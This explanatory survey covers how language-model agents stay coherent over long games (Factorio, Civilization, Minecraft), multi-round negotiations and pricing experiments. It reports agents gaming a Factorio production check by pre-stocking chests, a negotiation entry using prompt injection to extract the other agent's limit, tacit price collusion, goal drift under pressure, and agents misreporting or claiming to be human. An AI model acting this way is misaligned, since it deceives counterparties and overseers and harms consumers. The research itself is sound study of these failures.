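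In Factorio, the player starts with raw resources such as iron ore, coal and water, and builds machines that turn them into increasingly complicated goods. The usual long-term aim is to launch a rocket. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) connects language models to the game through Python. The agent writes a short program, the harness runs it in the game, and the agent reads the printed output and any error messages.

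A program might find the nearest iron ore, place a drill on it, put a chest where the drill drops its ore and check that the drill is working. The agent can also define its own functions and reuse them later. The harness keeps the last 32 steps in full and summarizes everything older in 1,024 tokens, so after a few thousand steps the factory shows much more of the agent's past work than the agent's memory does.

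In the fixed tasks, called lab-play, the agent gets all the parts it needs and has to build a production line that makes one item, usually at a rate of 16 a minute. The original version has 24 of these tasks, and the one Hopkins and colleagues published at NeurIPS has 33. In open play, the agent gets a huge map and 5,000 steps to "build the largest factory possible". Its production score is the total value of everything it makes, and goods that take more stages to produce are worth more. Open play therefore also tests whether the agent can choose useful goals.

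The 2025 study tested models from 2024 and very early 2025, which newer ones have long since replaced.

| Model | Success rate in lab-play |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed seven of the 24 tasks. In open play, its median production score was 293,206, more than five times the 54,998 of Meta's Llama 3.3. Yet Llama reached 26 milestones, such as making a new kind of item, compared with Claude's 28. Llama could make nearly as many different things, but it didn't build the production lines to make them in quantity.

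Gemini and DeepSeek built simple automated lines when a lab task required one but rarely tried to in open play. Gemini instead made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps. The models seem to have the skill but not use it unprompted, although open play is also harder because the agent has to gather its own materials. Claude was the only model that kept investing in research. Around step 3,000 it started using electric mining drills, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000.

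### Where the production lines break

A worked example on the project's website, *Factorio Learning Environment*, shows how quickly a production chain grows. The agent has to make 16 iron gear wheels a minute. Each gear takes two iron plates, so the agent needs 32 plates a minute. One electric drill mines 30 pieces of ore a minute, so the agent needs two drills. It also needs two furnaces, an assembling machine and a power supply.

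The agent in the example built all of these without much trouble but struggled to connect them. Two storage chests blocked the conveyor belts. The agent removed the chests and tried again, but got another error because a third chest stood in front of the assembling machine. It removed that one too, and the line worked.

The simplest science pack, an item that players use for research, needs gears as well as copper plates, so the agent has to add a second mining and smelting section and another assembly stage without disrupting what already works. The models in the 2025 study usually got the power supply and plate production working but failed to add the rest. According to Hopkins and colleagues, even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when an item had over three ingredients.

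Many of these failures had little to do with coherence. The models placed machines too close together or left no room for belts, which are errors of spatial reasoning. Lab tasks are also short, with at most 128 interactions with the game. The agents' repairs are better evidence about coherence. When output was too low, agents checked whether each machine was running but not whether the whole layout made sense, and they often broke sections that had been working. In one run, GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message every time.

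By September 2025, models had improved a lot. In version 0.3.0 of the environment, they solved some of the harder half of the tasks for the first time, including making items that depend on more than a dozen ingredients. The success rates aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because the newer test counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. GPT-5 recovered well from errors, while Grok 4 often got stuck repeating failed repairs. About 41% of Grok 4's steps produced errors, against 23% for Claude Opus 4.1.

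Some of the successes were less impressive than they sound, because agents often carried materials by hand and stored them in chests instead of building a complete production line. The test is meant to detect this by measuring production for 60 seconds while the agent leaves its factory alone. But an agent could put 32 plates in a chest beside the assembling machine beforehand, and the machine would make 16 gears in that minute even if no drill was running. A higher production target would make this impractical.

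According to the project's website, the models of September 2025 were "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards. That assessment is more than a year old, and scores in other long-running games have risen a great deal since.

### Civilization with the game's own AI moving the units

In a Factorio lab task, nobody competes with the agent. In Civilization, each player leads a people from ancient times to the space age, and rivals can win first by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. By the middle of a game, a player may have to manage ten cities and 50 units every turn.

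One way to reduce this burden is to let the model choose the strategy and leave the details to ordinary software. The idea predates language models. *Terra Nova* (2025), which introduces a test environment modelled on Civilization V, describes a 2010 system by Amato and Shani that learned to choose among four preset styles of play, each carried out by a fixed program.

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models in Civilization V. It used Vox Populi, a fan-made version of the game with a stronger built-in AI. After each of its turns, the model reads a report on the state of the game. It can then choose the kind of victory to pursue, its economic and military priorities, and what to research next. It also sets a diplomatic "persona", which makes the built-in AI more or less likely to declare war, make friends or deceive.

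The built-in AI then moves the units, runs the cities and handles diplomacy. The model influences it mostly by changing weights in its calculations. If the model selects "WinningWars", for example, the AI becomes more likely to attack, but the model can't order an archer to defend a particular hill.

Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete games on a small map with four players. The built-in AI controlled three players in every game and the fourth in 919 games. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set the fourth player's strategy in 983 games, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 did so in 425. Games lasted about 375 turns on average.

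The models won about as often as the built-in AI. After adjusting for the civilization each player led, GPT-OSS's win rate was 2.65 percentage points lower and GLM's was 1.61 points lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Four equal players would each win about 25% of the time, so GPT-OSS probably won a little over 22% of its games. Based on the reported significance level, the true difference for GPT-OSS could be between about 6.5 points lower and one point higher. Leading the Songhai instead of an average civilization had a much larger effect, raising the win rate by 31.7 points.

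Matching the built-in AI doesn't show that the models were good strategists. Both sides used the same software to fight battles and run cities, and the choice of strategy may hardly affect who wins on this map. Chen and colleagues didn't test a player whose strategy was random or never changed. If such a player also won about 25% of its games, the models' result would be very weak evidence of strategic skill.

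The models' choices clearly affected how the games went, though. GPT-OSS spent far more of its time pursuing conquest than the built-in AI did, and conquest's share of its wins was 31.5 percentage points higher. This at least shows that a model can steer a long game towards the kind of victory it pursues without controlling the details.

It also did so with almost no memory. Each turn, the model saw only the current state of the game, recent events, and its last decision and stated reason. Its plan continued from turn to turn through the armies it had already built and the strategy already in force. GLM-4.6 changed strategy 13.9 times per 100 turns and GPT-OSS 34 times, compared with 51.6 for the built-in AI. However, the models could choose to keep things as they were, so sticking to one strategy for a long time doesn't prove that they were planning ahead.

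Chen and colleagues call this stubbornness, and some of it was harmful. The models sometimes switched to "WinningWars" while losing a war, although they were instructed to avoid wishful thinking. In a sample from turn 12, the model's stored reason is that its culture strategy is "executing perfectly" and needs no changes. The model reads this before making its next decision, which is unlikely to help it notice if the plan has stopped working.

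### Civilization without that help

Models do worse when they have to run everything themselves. *CivRealm* (2024) had language models play Freeciv, a free game based on Civilization. According to Chen and colleagues, those agents struggled to defend themselves, manage the economy and survive a full game. In Vox Deorum, players led by either model survived about 97.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the built-in AI. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but the software that handled the fighting probably explains most of it.

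*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson et al., 2026) tested newer agents on Civilization VI without a built-in helper. The agents play through 76 tools, and a game can last over 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls. They won three of 23 games, all by science victory in the easiest scenario, which accounted for 19 of the games. These results are too few to rank the models, so the researchers looked at how the agents behaved.

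An agent in CivBench sees only the information it requests, whereas a human player notices many things on the screen without trying. The agent's instructions recommend checking every 20 turns how close each rival is to winning, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of the 20 games they lost, they hadn't checked at all in the last 20 turns, so the defeat may have come without warning. In Vox Deorum, the harness includes this information in every report, so the model doesn't have to request it.

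Checking more often might not have prevented these losses. An agent that discovers a rival's spaceship 15 turns before launch may have no army close enough to stop it. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that agents that check more often win more.

They also measured whether agents carried out their own plans. The agents wrote regular diary entries, and the researchers counted how many of the concrete plans in them the agents acted on within ten turns. A plan that an agent partly carried out counted as half. If an agent planned four things, did two and started a third, it would score

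(2 + 0.5) / 4 = 62.5%.

The models scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Some of the missing actions were probably sensible changes of plan. If barbarians attack, an agent should delay the library it had planned and train soldiers. The measure doesn't distinguish such changes from forgetting, so the share of missing actions is an upper limit on how often agents lost track of their plans.

Letting the built-in AI move the units is also cheaper. A game with GPT-OSS in Vox Deorum cost about $0.86, while a CivBench game cost $31 to $229.

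### Minecraft: a library of working programs

Minecraft has no required goal. Players gather materials, make tools and use them to reach better materials. *Voyager* (2023) introduced an agent of the same name that explored the game without human help. Its creators describe it as the first language-model agent in Minecraft to keep learning new skills as it played. The models behind it are long out of date, but its design still matters because the agent stores what it learns as code.

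Voyager has three parts. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends it with visual input, describes how they fit together:

- A curriculum agent chooses the next task by looking at the current situation, including nearby blocks and the items the player is carrying.
- An action agent writes a JavaScript program to do the task. If the program succeeds, Voyager saves it in a skill library, where later programs can build on it.
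- A critic agent checks whether the task really succeeded. If it didn't, the action agent tries again with the critic's feedback and any error messages from the game.

Suppose the player is carrying some wood. The curriculum agent might suggest a wooden pickaxe, and the action agent writes a program to make one. If the program tries to make the pickaxe without a crafting table, the game reports an error and the action agent corrects the program. Later, a program for mining iron can call the saved pickaxe program.

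The parts depend on each other. Without the curriculum, the agent might attempt a diamond tool before it could mine stone. Without the library, it would have to write longer and longer programs from scratch. And if nothing checked the results, a faulty pickaxe program could enter the library and break every later program that used it.

Voyager could also use its library to solve unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world, while the methods it was compared with struggled. This is a good test of stored skills because the agent loses every tool and shelter it has built and keeps only the code in its library.

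Voyager's long runs are weaker evidence of long-horizon coherence, though. Its overall aim was to explore and find new things, and it chose each task based on what was around it, so it had little opportunity to drift from an assigned task.

Later agents have taken on longer goals that people set for them. According to *MineEvolve* (2026), many now use a language model to plan and a separate controller to carry out the movements, much as Vox Deorum does in Civilization. Optimus-2, for example, has a controller that takes account of the goal, what the agent sees and its recent actions. But a good controller doesn't help if the plan is wrong, so researchers have also started giving agents a memory of how earlier plans turned out.

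Four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon killed Minecraft's final boss in 27 hours, which shows how far Minecraft agents have come since Voyager. Each agent ran a new program roughly every two minutes. They died about once every 11 minutes on average, so they won partly because Minecraft lets players respawn.

### Goals, mistakes and stored progress

| Game | Who sets the goal? | Can the agent undo mistakes? | Where does progress last? |
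|---|---|---|---|
| Factorio, lab-play | Researchers | Usually, by moving machines | In the factory |
| Factorio, open play | Researchers set the main goal, the agent chooses the steps | Usually, by rebuilding | In the factory and in saved functions |
| Civilization | The agent often chooses how to win | Often not, because rivals keep advancing | In cities and armies that rivals can destroy |
| Minecraft with Voyager | The agent | Usually, since players return after dying | In tools, buildings and saved programs |

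An agent that forgets its plan for 50 steps in Factorio loses time, but its drills keep running, whereas in Civilization a rival may take a city during a similar lapse. A score in Factorio or Minecraft therefore may not reveal lapses that would lose a game of Civilization.

A working factory also reduces how much the agent has to remember. In one task in *Factoriax* (2026), a simulator based on Factorio for training game-playing agents, the agent has to build a rocket from 100 hulls and 100 engine units within 2,000 ticks, with one action per tick. By hand, it would have only ten actions for each part, including mining the ore. It has to build machines that keep producing parts while it does something else, and once the machines work, it can forget how it built them.

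But mistakes persist in the game world too. In the Factorio environment, a misplaced machine often led to a series of failures, because the agents had lost track of the layout and couldn't reorganise it.

### Why saved skills can replace some coherence

A saved program turns many decisions into one. Suppose making a tool takes 30 decisions, and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. If a single error ruins the attempt, the model succeeds only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). If it has to make five such tools in a row, its chance of success falls to about 5%.

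With a reliable program for each tool, the model makes five decisions instead of 150, and its chance of success is about 90%. It is no better at any single decision, and it doesn't need a longer context window. Real programs are less reliable, for instance when the terrain is different, and a model can often correct an error, but the example still shows how an agent could last much longer without becoming more coherent.

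Saved code therefore makes a long run harder to interpret, as the helpers in the Pokémon harnesses did. If an agent completes a long task with a large library, we need to know how many decisions the agent had to keep consistent and whether the model wrote the library.

Models don't always save skills when they have a way to. The agents in the September 2025 Factorio tests could define reusable functions, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro commonly did. The others kept using the basic commands, which left them with more decisions to get right as their factories grew.

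Saved programs also help an agent repeat a task more than they help it decide whether the task is still worth doing. A program for making pickaxes will make another even when the player already has 20. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pricing program but still had to decide which products to sell.

Saved code is even less useful in Civilization, where the right move depends on what rivals are doing, so researchers have tried saving other information. *SAGA* (2026) compares several planning methods in Freeciv, including one that keeps a running summary of the game and one that looks up similar situations from earlier games. Records of earlier games may show an agent how to survive an invasion, but they don't contain the promises it has made to its neighbour in the current game.

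## Negotiation over many rounds

A negotiation is much shorter than a game of Civilization, but it gives an agent many chances to contradict itself. It has to keep track of what it wants, what it has already offered and what it must not reveal, while the other side tries to change the agent's mind.

### One buyer and one seller

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether agents stay loyal to the people they represent. In one case, a seller asks $15,000 for a used Honda Civic and won't go below $12,000. That minimum is the seller's reservation price, the worst price the seller would accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents have reservation prices because they can always trade at those prices elsewhere.

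Suppose the buyer would pay at most $14,000. Any price between $12,000 and $14,000 leaves both sides better off, and this range is the zone of agreement. The buyer and seller are bargaining over how to split $2,000.

A gain is usually worth less if it is delayed. Economists describe this with a discount factor, d, which is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it comes one round later. If d is 0.9, the $2,000 is worth $1,800 after one round and $1,620 after two.

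In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two perfectly rational bargainers would split the money if they took turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. *Information Bargaining* (2025) restates the result. Let x be the share that goes to whoever is making the offer. If the buyer refuses the seller's offer, the buyer makes the next one and gets x, but a round later, so refusing is worth only d·x today. The seller therefore offers the buyer d·x and keeps the rest:

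x = 1 − d·x, so x = 1 / (1 + d).

When d is 0.9, x is about 0.53. A seller who goes first gets about $1,053 of the $2,000 by naming a price of $13,053. The buyer accepts at once, because the remaining $947 is exactly what waiting would be worth.

The more patient side does better. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) uses the general formula to choose an agent's offers. Under that formula, the seller's share falls to about 34% if the buyer's discount factor is 0.95 and the seller's is still 0.9.

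Most of the assumptions behind this result don't hold in real dialogues. The buyer doesn't know about the $12,000, the conversation has a message limit, and an extra message often carries no penalty. Talk can also change what people accept. When each side has private information, some delay can be rational, since refusing a decent offer may show that the buyer isn't desperate. A slow agreement is therefore not in itself a sign of incoherence.

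*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, gives its agents rules that apply however the talks go. An agent must never accept a price beyond its limit, never reveal that limit, and move its offers in only one direction, so a buyer who has offered $12,800 can't later offer $12,500.

### Early results

The first experiments used models that are now long out of date. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had several parties with different priorities negotiate a joint deal. They found that a greedy or manipulative agent could change how the others behaved, sometimes to its own benefit. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three types of negotiation. According to *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), models in NegotiationArena could make deals but often chose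 poor strategies, and newer models quickly made those results outdated.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson et al., 2024) found that models failed to keep consistent strategic goals over several turns, according to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026). *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon et al., 2024) found that the dialogue could confuse models about their own situation even when the prompt described it. For instance, a seller's agent might lose track of its own priorities after a long discussion of the buyer's.

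### Accepting a bad deal

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand negotiated with a seller who didn't have it, and each contract set a quantity and a total payment. The instructions included the profit formulas, so the agents could work out whether a contract would lose money.

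The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. Ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25, even allowing for the delay that private information makes sensible. By going more slowly, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how patient they were supposed to be. But some of the extra talk was useful. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and found better contracts, worth 98.9% of the possible gains against 91.0%, before subtracting losses from delay.

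The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the flagships, which included GPT-5.2 and which newer models have since overtaken. Some of these mistakes were probably arithmetic. Judging a contract with two terms takes more calculation than comparing two prices, so a model that gets it wrong hasn't necessarily forgotten its goal.

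Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found the same kind of mistake in a version of Abdelnabi's game. Five parties negotiate over five issues in a project, such as budget and location. Each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party scores the options privately and is better off without a deal if its total score would fall below a set minimum. A deal needs four of the five votes within 15 rounds, and one party secretly wants the talks to fail.

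| Model | Games with a deal | Share of deals where a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning had the highest agreement rate, but most of its deals were ones that at least one agent should have refused because the offer was below its minimum. Forgetting can't explain this, because the minimum was in the agent's prompt every time it voted. The agents probably didn't check the offer against it, which would explain why reasoning helped so much.

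### Giving away the limit

The seller of the Honda also tells the agent not to reveal the $12,000 minimum, or even that there is one. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. Revealing either would be worse than making a poor offer, because the agent can improve its next offer but can't make the buyer forget what it revealed.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports how much such information was worth in a competition led from MIT. The 253 participants wrote instructions for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy or a job. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the results describe an outdated model.

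The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its position. It then pushed back on any offer worse than the position its opponent had revealed. Opponents' ratings of the experience put this entry in the bottom 4%, which ruined its overall ranking. The overall winner had its agent prepare a detailed plan before the talks and protected that plan from prompt injection. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

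An agent can follow every rule about secrecy and still reveal its limit through the pattern of its offers. If a seller's agent asks for $15,000, then $13,500, then $12,750, then $12,375, each concession is half the size of the last, and a buyer who notices can work out that the offers are approaching $12,000. Only someone who looks at the whole series of offers will see the mistake.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) acknowledges this kind of leak but doesn't score it. It also notes that current models often fail to exploit a limit even when they know it. A leak may therefore do little harm against another language model but a lot against a person or a purpose-built program.

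### How much the instructions matter

In the competition, agents whose instructions stressed warmth reached deals more often but got less out of each one, while dominant agents got more. Liang and Xu found that the discount factor stated in the prompt had more influence than any other setting. It accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides split the gains. A company can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if delay did little harm, regardless of how much harm it actually does. Liang and Xu also found that allowing only numerical offers raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% when two copies of GPT-5-mini bargained with each other.

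Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides contrary evidence. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the personal belongings of 69 employees in an office marketplace, and nobody could intervene once trading started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees asked for aggressive bargaining, but this made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those employees had set.

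The choice of model did matter. In parallel markets whose deals didn't count, Anthropic gave some people the small Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

These results are compatible. Everyone in the competition used the same model, so entries could differ only in their instructions, which participants had days to test and refine. The Anthropic employees expressed a preference in an interview of less than ten minutes. With 69 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

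Sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say how coherent a model is in general. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites researchers who tried to reproduce the results of Abdelnabi and colleagues and found that scores could depend on the model and the software configuration. Style is also a poor guide to coherence. One of Anthropic's agents haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, as its owner had asked. Another stayed on task and arranged a day out with a colleague's dog, but it lost track of being an AI and said it had been busy moving into a new place.

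### High prices without an agreement

The agents in the vending arena fixed prices by email. Sellers that can't communicate can also keep prices high if they compete with each other often enough. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the usual explanation is that each firm avoids a profitable price cut because it expects the others to retaliate, for example with a price war.

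In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this with two agents that each set a price in each of 300 periods. The agents weren't told how demand worked or that their rival was a computer. Each saw the prices and its own sales from the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period.

The study's demand formula shows why retaliation works. Suppose each unit costs $1 to make. If both firms charge the monopoly price of about $1.92, each earns about $34 a period. A firm that cuts its price to $1.66 earns about $41 until its rival reacts. If both then fall to the competitive price of about $1.47, where neither can gain by changing its price alone, each earns only $22. A single period of price war therefore loses the firm more than a period of undercutting gained it. Rewards work in the same way,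 since a firm that raises its price benefits if its rival follows.

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, 21 times each. Neither set suggested cooperating with the rival, but prices ended above the competitive level with both. When the instructions repeated that the agent should protect long-run profit, total profits came close to those of a monopolist. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The researchers did the original runs in the winter of 2023–24 and report that the findings also held for GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

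To test whether concerns about a price war in the agents' plans affected their prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding one. This led to prices that were higher by about 5% of the monopolist's markup, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which may have contributed, but the opposite effects of the two kinds of sentence suggest that the agents acted on the plans they read.

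The punishments were mild. In the high-price runs, an agent responded to a ten-cent cut by lowering its price about one cent in the next period, and in the other runs by about a fifth of a cent. In the example above, the cut to $1.66 would still be profitable after such a weak response. An agent's own last price predicted its next one much more strongly than its rival's price did. High prices may therefore have lasted partly because the agents were cautious and tended to repeat their prices, although a large, sudden cut might have provoked a stronger reaction than the usual small changes did.

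### Can repeated dealings supply the length?

Most negotiation tests end within tens of messages. Liang and Xu's agents needed about three rounds, and the longest possible game in Sarker and colleagues' study has 15 proposals and 60 votes. The whole conversation can fit in a modern context window, so when an agent breaks a commitment, the commitment is usually still in its context. Negotiation is therefore a good test of whether an agent sticks to its commitments, but it can't show whether the agent would still honour them a thousand messages later.

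The best reply to this objection is that real negotiators meet again and need to remember how earlier deals went. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters and suggest that warmth might matter more, or differently, once agents can remember each other. Memory does seem to change how agents deal with each other. In *SCARCE* (2026), where coding agents bid for time to work on their tasks, agents appealed to reputation and formed coalitions only when they could remember earlier tasks.

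Sarker and colleagues tested the value of reputation. The same five parties played 20 games in a row, each about a new project. After every game, each agent gave every other party a trust score between 0 and 1, and only these scores carried over to the next game. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments.

Yet the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast still failed to agree in roughly half to two-thirds of games, although every game had a deal that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the saboteur. Some agents turned down an acceptable offer from a party they trusted because there were plenty of rounds left. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and wrongly concluded the deal was lost.

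The researchers then gave Grok the same scores with instructions on how to use them. In games with only one hard bargainer among the honest parties, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Random scores with the same instructions raised agreement much less, so the information about the saboteur mattered. Gemini's scores were at least as accurate as Grok's overall, but the instructions didn't help it much. These agents could see the scores when they voted but made little use of them, whereas Luna, the manager of the San Francisco shop, failed to look up a policy in its memory.

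Repeated negotiations only partly make up for the shortness of single ones. Twenty games can last 300 rounds, but each agent carries just four numbers from one game to the next, and the harness puts them in the prompt. In the pricing experiment, an agent could keep its price high for 300 periods by copying its price from the previous period. A harder test would let agents keep their own notes about the same partners, and would have a promise made in the third game fall due in the seventeenth. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 and Diplomacy do deal with the same suppliers or allies again after a long time, but they can also fail for many reasons unrelated to their promises.

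## How long runs fail, and why

An agent can get the same poor score because it forgot its goal, gave up, believed something false or let somebody cheat it. Researchers mostly noticed these failures by reading the logs of failed runs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) instead tried to cause one of these failures deliberately, by pressing agents running a simulated investment fund to abandon their goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the test with newer models.

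| Failure | Example from models of 2024–25 | Still seen in 2026 models? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread state | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini took goods in transit for delivered ones (Vending-Bench) | Yes. Claude Opus 4.7 took a healing centre for a shop (Pokémon) |
| Derailment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported its daily fee to the FBI (Vending-Bench) | Rarely. Leading models last the whole simulated year (Vending-Bench 2) |
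| Loop | GPT-4o misused one command 78 times in a row (Factorio) | Yes, but milder. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote one document about 100 times per run (Vending-Bench 2) |
| Drift | GPT-4o mini bought stocks that worked against its goal (investment fund) | Yes. Qwen3.7-Max gradually stopped looking for new products (MerchantBench) |
| Loss of activity | o3-mini spent long stretches only waiting for the next day (Vending-Bench) | Yes. Kimi K2.6 gave up on its shop on day 104 (MerchantBench) |
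| False memory | Claude Sonnet 3.7 recalled a talk with someone who didn't exist (office shop) | Yes. Qwen3.7-Max got the end date wrong by 80 days (MerchantBench) |
| Exploitation by others | Journalists persuaded Claude Sonnet 3.7 to give away its stock (newsroom shop) | Yes. Claude Opus 4.8 paid a fraudulent wholesaler over $9,000 (Vending-Bench 2) |

Of the failures described here, only derailment has largely disappeared from the best models. But the examples come from different tests, so they can't show how much rarer the other failures have become.

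One failure often leads to another. Kimi K2.6 wrongly concluded on day 104 that its online shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Qwen3.7-Max declined more slowly. In one of the two agent frameworks that Shi and colleagues tested, it acted in 68% of its turns in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Meanwhile, checks for supplier problems grew from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, so it was increasingly reacting to events instead of running the shop.

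He et al. describe coherence as a chain in which an agent has to notice a fact, record it, find it again and act on it. In their startup simulation, Grok 4.20 failed at the last step. It correctly wrote in its notes that the company had only a month's money left. With six days left, it accepted a contract from a client whose jobs it had failed every time.

### Long history or bad history?

Models may fail late in a run because they use information less well as their input grows. But a longer history also tends to contain more of their own mistakes, which they may be copying. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects with a task that needs no planning.

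The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, it receives one word per turn and has to add that word's number to a running total. Suppose "apple" is 12, "chair" is −7 and "river" is 30. The correct totals are 12, 5 and 35. If the model answers 6 on the second turn, its later totals will be off by one even if it adds every later number correctly. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, so 36 on the third turn would count as correct because the model added 30 to its previous total.

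Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so a small, constant risk of error doesn't fully explain the failures. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding two numbers when they didn't have to keep a total, which suggests that they had difficulty keeping track of a value that changes.

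Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. If the history has no errors, any decline must come from its length. Smaller models did decline, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. When the history did contain errors, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models.

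Length alone therefore mattered little for the large models, at least over 100 short turns. An agent handles much more text than that in a simulated year, so longer inputs could still cause trouble. The result also suggests another possible reason why GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory in the vending experiment, since an agent that keeps more history also sees more of its old mistakes.

Wrong answers in the history no longer lowered accuracy when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Training these models with rewards for correct answers may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way, or the models may work through each turn afresh because the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns.

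Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of failed runs from three agent benchmarks to see whether real agents fail in the same way. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% in WebShop (online shopping) looked similar. These are rough estimates by researchers who were looking for the pattern. An agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its history, or may not know what else to do.

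### When others push against the goal

In the simulated fund, the agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm called Apex Capital. Its instructions give it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent reads an update and buys or sells stocks. Some stocks suit its goal and others suit a competing one, such as profit. News articles and emails from stakeholders push the agent towards the competing goal, but none of them contains an order to switch.

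Arike and colleagues measure drift by comparing the agent's behavior under pressure with its behavior in a run without pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its available budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

All four models tested, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Scores fell significantly in every case when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

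Forgetting is unlikely to explain the high scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. Messages also worked better when they appealed to the agent's wish to be helpful or avoid harm than when they bluntly demanded a change. A model that keeps reading such appeals from the fund's own stakeholders might reasonably conclude that their wishes matter, or it might have leaned towards lower emissions from the start. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether drift was larger in this direction because of the models' own preferences or because of differences between the messages.

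In a second experiment, which required more memory, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. The other models also did worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

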